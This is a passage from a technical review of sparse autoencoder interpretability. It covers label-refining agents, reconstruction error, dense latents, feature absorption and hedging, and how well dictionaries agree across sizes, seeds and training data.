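so the model starts to write about cats and cars, and the label "cats and cars" gets a good intervention score. Ablation has an effect too. If a text is only about cats and $x = f_1$, removing $g$ leaves $\tfrac{1}{2} f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_2$, which halves the signal for "cat" and adds a negative one for "car". Both interventions change the output, even though no part of the model treats the mixture as a unit.

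Strong steering could also change the output partly through other features. Suppose another feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with that of Google DeepMind's "anger" latent. If the latent is added at 30 times its original strength, a layer that reads the other feature along that feature's direction would get a false reading of 3 times the latent's original strength.

When ablating a latent has no effect, the model may still use the information it encodes. For example, GPT-2 XL's dictionary had two latents for "wedding", and removing one would leave the other in place.

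How selectively a latent activates also doesn't predict how well it steers. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, in dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B. The best agent's latents scored 92.9 out of 100 at separating texts with the concept from similar texts without it, close to the 98.9 scored by latents that experts chose. For steering, measured against both normal output and a random direction, the best agent's latents scored 31.5 and the experts' scored 57.8.

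It seems fairer to conclude from the gap that activations are a poor guide to steering than to treat it as a weakness of the agents, as Tan and colleagues do. The agents could measure only activations during their search, and some of the experts' latents came from public presets for steering.

### Agents that revise their labels

Testing a label on new text makes it easier to correct. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that starts with four possible labels for a latent, writes texts to test each one, measures the activations, and accepts, rejects or refines the labels. Neuronpedia labeled one latent in Qwen3-4B as negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't".

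Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with Neuronpedia's on three models, using GPT-5 to write both sets. The agent's labels were much better for producing new texts that activated the latent, with accuracy rising from 0.12 to 0.67 in the largest improvement. The agent's labels were only slightly better for predicting activations on existing text, with gains between 0 and 0.18. The agent refines its labels by writing texts and checking whether they activate the latent, so one would expect it to do best on the measure that repeats this procedure. Each comparison covered only 10 latents.

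*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tested a similar loop on more latents. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 controls, scores the label on seven measures, and proposes a revision to improve the lowest scores. After up to four rounds, a revised label ranked first for 64 percent of latents with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

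These win rates don't show that revision improves the typical label. If the original label and its four revisions were all equally good, a revision would still rank first 80 percent of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro at one layer, the original won for 20.5 percent of latents and each of the four rounds of revision won for between 17.5 and 24.5 percent, which is close to an even split. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than any single round of revision.

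Individual cases are more convincing. One latent was originally labeled as expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responds to informal French. When quite different labels score about equally well, the agent reports that the latent may respond to several things, instead of choosing one label.

Tan and colleagues found that their agents designed useful contrasts between texts but often misinterpreted the results.

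He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use activations to train the labelling model. The model receives a latent's direction and proposes several labels, and another model writes texts from each one. Training favours labels whose texts strongly activate the latent over plausible labels whose texts don't. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained model's labels scored 46.1 for producing texts that activate the latent, compared with 21.0 for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40.0 for labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one attempt. A stronger labelling model would therefore provide most of the gain without special training.

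In one case, the default label was about coding and web development, and a text written from it didn't activate the latent. The trained model's label named the programming language Dart and several of its libraries, and a text written from it activated the latent at a strength of 135.5, compared with a previous recorded maximum of 80.6. Training rewards a label for the highest strength among its texts, so it may favour labels that list strong trigger words over those that describe the latent's usual activity.

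## What the list leaves out

A dictionary almost never rebuilds an activation vector exactly. The difference $e = x - \hat{x}$ may contain features missing from the list, so researchers try to measure how large it is and how much it affects the model's output.

### Two measures of completeness

Explained variance measures the size of the difference:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

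Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

The other measure puts the reconstruction back into the model. A researcher replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, lets the later layers run as usual, and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Researchers often compare this rise in the prediction loss with the rise from setting the activation to zero:

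$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Gao and colleagues argue that this score is too high because its baseline, a model whose residual stream is all zeros, predicts terribly. Their GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents scored 98.2 percent. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

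The two figures are compatible. Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally and 12 with the activations set to zero. A score of 98.2 percent then means a loss of 2.18. A model's loss falls slowly as its training compute grows, so even a rise this small can bring the loss up to that of a model trained with much less compute. For the same reason, the 10 percent figure doesn't mean the dictionary missed 90 percent of GPT-4's features.

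Neither measure is sensitive to rare features. Suppose that 100 features are active on an average token, all at strength 1, and that features are independent and nearly perpendicular. A feature active on a small share $p$ of tokens then contributes about $p$ to the variance, and the total variance is about 100. A million features that each occur once in a million tokens together contribute about 1, so a dictionary could miss all of them and still explain 99 percent of the variance.

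The loss is an average too. If the model needs a feature on one token in a million, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average rises by 0.000005. Someone looking for one rare feature, such as a feature for a particular kind of deception, would learn almost nothing from either number.

A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the latents would stay the same with more training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 5 million to 500 million tokens. With 5 million, the loss recovered was already close to its value at 500 million. But only 2 percent of the latents closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token dictionary, and at 50 million tokens the share was still only 29 percent. Two runs on the same data don't match completely either, so some of the mismatch has causes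 other than the amount of data.

### Concepts without a latent

A more direct test of coverage is to take concepts the model clearly knows and look for their latents. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label was specific to the concept.

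Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the dictionary of 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. They conclude that the model probably has many more features than they found.

The latents may also be missing because the model doesn't have a separate feature for every borough and instead identifies some of them by combining more general features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together. In that case, the list isn't missing a feature, but its reader has to work out that the entries belong together. The test also covers only the top five latents, so it would miss a borough latent that was active but weaker.

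Whether a concept had a latent depended strongly on how common it was. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. They estimated how often each name occurred in the training text, and compared this with the number of live latents in each dictionary. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below

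$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so the threshold was somewhat less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Under the rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that this is related to Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item in a collection is about $n$ times rarer than the most common one. If concepts follow this law and a dictionary learns the most common ones first, ten times as many latents would reach concepts ten times rarer. This also fits Peng and colleagues' theorem that small dictionaries recover the most common features.

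The experiment doesn't show whether the gaps come from the dictionaries or from Sonnet itself. Both were trained on similar text, so a concept that was rare in the dictionaries' training data was also rare in Sonnet's. Sonnet may have no feature for some of the rarest elements. The boroughs are better evidence of a gap in the dictionary, because Sonnet could list them when asked.

### The cost of rare features

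Training a dictionary to cover rare concepts takes a lot of compute, because each training step takes more compute when there are more latents, and training needs more text to include enough examples of those concepts. If the amount of text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the total compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute.

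The true figure may be lower. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew only as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. At that rate, the same increase would take about 1,500 times as much compute. But they point out that this trend must eventually end, because each latent would otherwise have almost no data to learn from.

Both teams also found that the training loss falls along a predictable curve, called a scaling law. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the loss (which combined the reconstruction error with the L1 penalty) fell roughly as a power of the compute, as long as the researchers divided the compute well between more latents and longer training. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the share of GPT-4's activations that their dictionaries failed to reconstruct. With 32 latents active at a time, it works out to

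$$\text{unexplained share} \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

Enlarging the dictionary shrinks only the first term, and halving that term takes about 70 times as many latents. According to the formula, 131,000 latents leave 42 percent unexplained, 16 million leave 30 percent, and a billion would leave 25 percent. Allowing 128 active latents instead of 32 lowers the second term only from 20 to 18 percent.

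The decline is slow for other models too. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents between 0.12 and 0.18 for dictionaries trained on text embeddings. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly with dictionary size for those models.

Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They expect that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did. They suggest looking for methods that learn rare features from less data, or for dictionaries that need less compute per step because they use only some of their latents for each vector.

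It isn't clear what the constant in Gao and colleagues' formula represents. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary could learn. If it is noise, the dictionary isn't missing anything that belongs on the list.

### What the remainder contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call the error $e$ dark matter and ask how much of it a linear function of the activation $x$ can predict.

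To see why this is informative, suppose a dictionary has learned every feature except one, whose direction $f$ is perpendicular to all the others. The error is then

$$e = (x \cdot f)\,f$$

which is a linear function of $x$. A missing feature of this kind therefore makes the error linearly predictable. Mistakes that the encoder makes, such as leaving out a latent just below its cutoff, usually depend on $x$ in a more complicated way.

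The team fitted a matrix $B$ to best predict the error $e$ from the activation $x$, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. It explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with 70 to 95 percent of its variance explained. Shrinkage alone doesn't account for the predictions of $B$. A reconstruction that is 10 percent too short leaves an error of $0.1x$, so if $B$ only corrected for shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as $x$, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual value was about 0.5.

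One can therefore split an activation into three parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + r$$

where $r$ is what neither the dictionary nor the linear prediction explains. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the linear part $Bx$ shrank as dictionaries got wider, but $r$ stayed about the same size when the number of active latents was fixed. In some other layers, $r$ also shrank somewhat. Larger dictionaries mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

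Engels and colleagues think that the linear part consists largely of features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, and that most of $r$ is error the autoencoder introduces. They tested this by training a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on $r$ left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and an autoencoder trained on pure encoder mistakes should arguably have done much worse.

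In an appendix, the team also reports a problem with this interpretation. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and simulated dictionaries by deleting some of the features. They added no noise or encoder mistakes, so a linear prediction should have recovered everything that was missing, but it didn't, especially when about half of the features were gone. This makes sense because the missing features can't occupy a separate part of the space when there are 25 times as many directions as dimensions. The test worked much better on artificial data built from a real dictionary's latents. Still, it seems that $r$ could contain missing features too, if they are packed tightly enough. Features that don't lie along a single direction may also contribute to $r$.

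The model's predictions depend on $r$, whatever it is, so it isn't harmless noise. When the team added either $r$ or the linear part back to the reconstruction, the prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

Gradient pursuit, a better search method for the active latents, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left $r$ almost unchanged. Reconstructions of earlier parts of the network did somewhat better, each predicting between 4 and 14 percent of $r$.

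### Latents that are active on many tokens

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that each feature is usually absent, but some information is relevant to nearly every token. For example, a model has to represent its position in a sentence to end it at the right point. Most dictionaries contain some dense latents, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens and are hard to label.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that most dense latents aren't accidents of training. They trained an autoencoder on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on the result. The new one had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again.

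This shows that something in the activations produces the dense latents, but not that each dense latent is a feature. If one were a blend of many sparse features, removing its direction would probably also stop it from coming back. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be such blends, and that others may be mixtures of the model's real dense features.

The evidence is stronger for the latents with a known function. Some in the early layers track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. In the late layer, 21 dense latents raise or lower the scores of next words that begin with a particular letter.

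One pair in that layer has almost no direct effect on which word the model predicts, but its activation closely follows how uncertain the prediction is. The likely mechanism is the normalisation at the end of the network, which divides the vector by its overall size. Adding a large component that doesn't favour any word shrinks everything else, so the words' scores move closer together and the model becomes less certain. Removing the pair's direction made the model more certain, and this effect was much weaker when the researchers held the normalisation fixed.

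Other dense latents don't seem to have a fixed meaning. In one text, a pair in a middle layer distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Steering with the pair pushed the model towards whichever topic the latent had marked in that text. A language model judging the results found 4 percent unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 71 percent unclear when it compared them with examples from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair may mark the current topic, whatever that is, though they can't rule out a general property that is hard to put into words. If the pair does mark the current topic, no single label for such a latent would be correct.

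Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so two latents may stand for one property. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they found. If a training penalty like the one in Gemma Scope 2 removes dense latents, the information they carried is still in the activations, and it has to end up in the remainder or spread across sparser latents. A dictionary without dense latents therefore isn't necessarily more complete.

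### Narrow dictionaries and extra latents

If a dictionary has too few latents to cover every feature, one option is to train it on less varied text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents. Some latents were as specific as "infectious mononucleosis". The linearly predictable part of the error shrank, which fits the idea that this part contains features that broad dictionaries haven't learned.

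O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. That goes beyond their evidence, because explained variance is insensitive to rare concepts, including medical ones. About 94 percent of their examples came from one collection of uniformly formatted exam questions, so some of the advantage over Gemma Scope may come from learning the format rather than medical concepts.

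Another option is to keep the old dictionary and add latents for what it misses. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, freeze an existing autoencoder and train a small second one to predict its error on one kind of text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two. The second autoencoder had only 1,024 latents, with about five active at a time:

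| Text | Language model | Explained variance, before and after | Prediction loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.94, 0.77 |
| Chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55, 0.70 | 1.21, 1.00 |
| Russian | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46, 0.73 | 4.72, 2.06 |
| Russian | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66, 0.71 | 2.54, 2.41 |
| UN debates | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69, 0.77 | 2.46, 2.28 |
| UN debates | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67, 0.76 | 2.35, 2.24 |

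Average variance explained can hide poor results on one kind of text. The original dictionary for Qwen explained 72 percent of the variance on general web text, but only 46 percent on Russian.

Adding the new latents changed the results on general text by less than 1 percent. Retraining the whole dictionary on UN debates worked better on the debates, raising explained variance there to 0.85, but lowered it on general text from 0.72 to 0.52. The second autoencoder had only a small advantage over a simpler method, in which Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 latents to the original dictionary and trained only those. The simpler method reached the same explained variance on the debates with slightly more latents active.

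*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the process by training a series of autoencoders, each on what the previous ones left over. This resembles matching pursuit, but with a new dictionary at every step.

Both remedies make discovery less open-ended, because researchers have to choose the domain in advance.

### What a complete list would require

Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, and they don't know how they could tell whether they had found them all. Without a known total, a claim that a list is complete has to rest on tests of what the list leaves out.

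If a feature is a property that the model uses, dropping the remainder by replacing activations with their reconstructions should not change the model's outputs, even many tokens later. This has to hold for individual texts, because an average can hide rare failures. Even if a dictionary passes on $N$ randomly chosen tokens without failure, one can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. A test on 10 million tokens could easily miss a feature that matters once in 10 million tokens.

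Researchers would also have to search for features missing from the list. Concepts the model demonstrably knows, like the London boroughs, should have a latent or a known combination of latents. A new dictionary trained on the reconstruction error shouldn't find any latents that affect the output.

A list can be wrong even when it leaves no remainder, as in the pentagon example. Researchers therefore also need evidence that the latents are the model's own features. They can check this directly only in synthetic data where they chose the features themselves.

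A claim about a single computation would be easier to support. A researcher could argue that no feature related to deception contributed to a particular answer without listing everything the model can represent. They would only need to show that the answer stays the same when the remainder is removed, and that the latents active on that text don't represent deception, individually or in combination.

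## Why different dictionaries give different features

Two teams can train sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same model and get different lists of features for the same activation vector. The list depends on how many latents the dictionary has, how many can be active at once, how much training text the team uses, and even the random starting weights. A latent that keeps appearing when these factors change is a better candidate for one of the model's own features than one that appears in only one dictionary.

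### Larger dictionaries split features

Bricken and colleagues noticed that larger dictionaries use several latents for concepts that smaller ones represent with one, which they call feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to all base64 text. With 4,096 latents, there were three. One responded more strongly to letters, one responded more strongly to digits, and one responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more.

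The split between letters and digits reflects a real difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token, so a single digit is never followed by another. As a result, the latent for digits raises the probability that the next token is a digit much less than the latent for letters does.

Latents can merge as well as split when a dictionary grows, so the splits don't form a neat tree. Bricken and colleagues still conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" which a dictionary of unlimited size would contain. Features with similar meanings would have similar directions, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster of similar features with one less specific latent. If so, the exact size of a dictionary matters little, because a small one is a coarser summary of the same features.

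Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports that one Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect the letter in either case can use both latents.

### Absorption

The same study found a worse kind of split. Latent 6510 in a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to detect tokens that start with "s". It does so fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it isn't active on the token "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe finds the first letter in the activation. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

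Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 also carries first-letter information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is on its words, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the part of latent 1085 along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The specific latent had therefore absorbed the general feature, leaving the general latent with an exception that can't be guessed from its label.

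Sparsity training favours this arrangement, just as it can favour leaving "dog" off the list for a text about poodles. Let $f_1$ be "starts with s" and $f_2$ be "short", with perpendicular directions of length 1, and let both have strength 1 when present. "Short" never occurs without "starts with s". Consider encoder rows $e_1, e_2$ and decoder directions $d_1, d_2$ that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

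$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

On a word such as "sun", the vector is $f_1$, so latent 1 has strength 1 and latent 2 has strength 0. On "short", the vector is $f_1 + f_2$, and the strengths are $1 - \delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The reconstruction error therefore can't distinguish the correct dictionary ($\delta = 0$) from complete absorption ($\delta = 1$). The average sum of strengths can:

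$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

Here $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with only the general one. If these are 5 and 20 percent, absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. This calculation assumes that $d_2$ can be longer than 1. If the directions have a fixed length, the strength of latent 2 on "short" rises to $\sqrt{2}$, still below the correct dictionary's total of 2. Complete absorption also uses one latent on "short" where the correct dictionary uses two, so methods that count active latents also favour it.

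Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. They trained a dictionary of four latents on four perpendicular features, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, the dictionary learned the absorbed version of that pair and still recovered the other two. Absorption was only partial when the strength of the general feature varied. That feature's latent then activated at 0.22 on a vector where the true strength was 1, and at zero where the true strength was 0.75.

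To measure absorption in real dictionaries, the team looked for tokens whose first letter a probe identified correctly while all the latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a token only if another latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and ablating it had a far larger effect than ablating any other. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out tokens where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent is weakly active. More training data may not reduce absorption, since Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on less data often had less of it.

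Tian, Tian and Hu found that latents in wider dictionaries miss more of the texts that fit their descriptions, and absorption could also be one reason for this. Enlarging a dictionary to find rare features therefore makes its general latents less reliable.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether there is one correct list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

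Their first experiment moved latents between eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the team used cosine similarity as a shortcut. Latents whose similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, and more similar ones usually harmed it.

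The dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 below this threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure". The closest directions to it in the 768-latent dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3, and that dictionary's reconstructions were clearly worse on texts with the phrase. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent, so it was missing features, not just describing them coarsely.

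The remaining latents in the larger dictionary could replace related ones in the smaller dictionary. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, which simple splitting wouldn't produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A model that stores three colours and three shapes has six features, and a blue square needs two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent for a blue square. This dictionary is sparser, but none of its latents matches a feature that the model stores separately.

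Their second experiment looked for such combinations by training a sparse autoencoder on the directions of another sparse autoencoder. This "meta-SAE" used about four of its 2,304 latents to describe each of 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The direction for rugby broke down into parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with "R". Given the descriptions of a latent's parts and five candidate labels, a language model picked the right label 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a dictionary of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

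These results show that many directions aren't atomic, but GPT-2 could still have a separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so its latents don't account for a large part of the typical direction. Bricken and colleagues also expect related features to have similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. An Einstein feature might therefore point partly towards "scientist" without being built from it. A meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, so its latents may themselves be absorbed or combined.

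Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests on eight text datasets, the effect of size on how well a single latent classified texts varied by dataset.

### Hedging

Making dictionaries smaller to avoid absorption causes a different problem, called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure to be sparse.

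The simplest case is a dictionary with one latent and data with two perpendicular features. Feature 1 occurs on 25 percent of vectors, and feature 2 occurs on a fifth of those and nowhere else. Ideally, the latent would point along $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$. Suppose instead that its direction is tilted towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$. Ignoring the autoencoder's constants and the sparsity penalty, the average squared error is

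$$0.2\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error that the tilt adds on vectors with feature 1 alone, and the second is the remaining error on vectors with both features. The total is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, which makes $\theta$ about 13 degrees. The latent then contains about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, and the error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. The autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues trained on this data learned almost exactly this mixture.

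A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because feature 2 occurs only when the latent is already active. It can help when two features are correlated but each can occur alone, because mixing them makes the latent active more often. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a *negative* amount of the second one, and the penalty doesn't help either. With independent features, the latent was correct, but the constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction included some of the missing feature.

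To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to an existing dictionary and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones, compared with a copy trained equally long without the additions, and subtracted the shift along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was much weaker in wider dictionaries but still present at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried.

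Almost every feature in a language model is probably correlated with others, and even very large dictionaries miss some features. Most latents therefore probably contain small amounts of features that aren't in their labels.

### The wrong number of active latents

Features can also mix in a dictionary that has enough latents for all of them. *Sparse but Wrong*, a paper Peng and colleagues cite, argues that an incorrect L0 (the average number of active latents) leads to incorrect features.

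Suppose a dictionary has two latents for two perpendicular features, but TopK allows only one latent at a time. Each feature occurs alone on 20 percent of vectors, and both occur together on 5 percent. If both latents point in the correct directions, the dictionary misses one of the features whenever both are present. It can reconstruct the vectors better if one latent stays correct and the other tilts to cover the vectors with both features. The best tilt comes from the same formula as in the hedging example, so the tilted latent again contains about a quarter as much of the other feature as of its own.

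If $k$ is too high, nothing forces the directions to be right. Take $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0, 1)$, which in this example never occur together, and let $k = 2$. A dictionary with directions along $(1, -0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 1)$ can rebuild both features exactly, for example

$$f_1 = 1.04\,(1, -0.2) + 0.21\,(-0.2, 1)$$

Both latents are now active whenever either feature is present. TopK does not penalize the strengths, so its loss is the same as for the correct dictionary.

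Results for latents that detect a word's first letter are consistent with this. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, these latents missed many words when L0 was low and were active on many wrong words when it was high. They did best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as the correct values, because the results varied from letter to letter. A dictionary has one average L0, so it may be too sparse for some features and not sparse enough for others.

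### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the training runs differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order to train a dictionary of 32,768 latents for the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M.

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers matched latents between dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize average similarity. They matched the encoder rows and the decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

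By this standard, two runs shared only 42 percent of their latents. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Agreement increased with longer training and decreased when the dictionary had more latents or allowed more to be active at once.

Labels for the unshared latents scored lower on average, but some of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a vague label about fragments of longer words. A single dictionary therefore misses interpretable latents that training with another seed would have produced.

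Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, where 94 percent of latents had a close match. They compared only decoder directions and didn't require one-to-one pairs, but these differences probably explain little, because Paulo and Belrose found that matching each latent to the nearest direction barely changed their results. The training method seems to matter more. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with L1 agreed more than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity. Researchers who choose TopK to avoid shrinkage may therefore get less reproducible latents.

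Some apparent agreement between public dictionaries may come from a shared random seed. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope. Studies that match latents between Gemma Scope dictionaries from different layers may therefore overestimate how well separate runs agree.

### Changing the amount of data

In their comparison of smaller training sets with one of 500 million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues kept the language model, dictionary size and training settings fixed, and used the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The percentages below are for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "close match" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7:

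| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, close match | ReLU with L1, same partner | ReLU with L1, close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67 | 2 | 76 | 28 |
| 25 million | 80 | 17 | 83 | 41 |
| 50 million | 83 | 29 | 85 | 47 |

Matching two latents across dictionaries is weak evidence that they represent the same feature. In one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, the latent from the dictionary trained on the small dataset responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative words such as "more".

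The L1 dictionaries agreed more here too, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because some of them had about 900 to 1,300 latents active on an average token, while the BatchTopK dictionaries had 80 or 160. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely with different seeds, so the runs may also have started from the same weights. If they did, dictionaries trained from different seeds might agree even less.

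According to a theorem in the study, a run on a fixed fraction of the data finds the same latents as the full run if there is enough data, training reaches the best possible solution, and all the best solutions contain the same latents. More data can help training reach the best solution, but it can't make the best solutions contain the same latents, because that depends on the activations and the training objective.

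### Do matching latents have the same effects?

Two latents can have nearly the same direction but be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compares the effects of ablating each one. The experiments used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the effects may differ in language models.

For each setting, Li trained five dictionaries from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched them with latents in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the encoder's output from ablating the first latent, and $\Delta'$ the change from ablating its partner. An ablation carries over if

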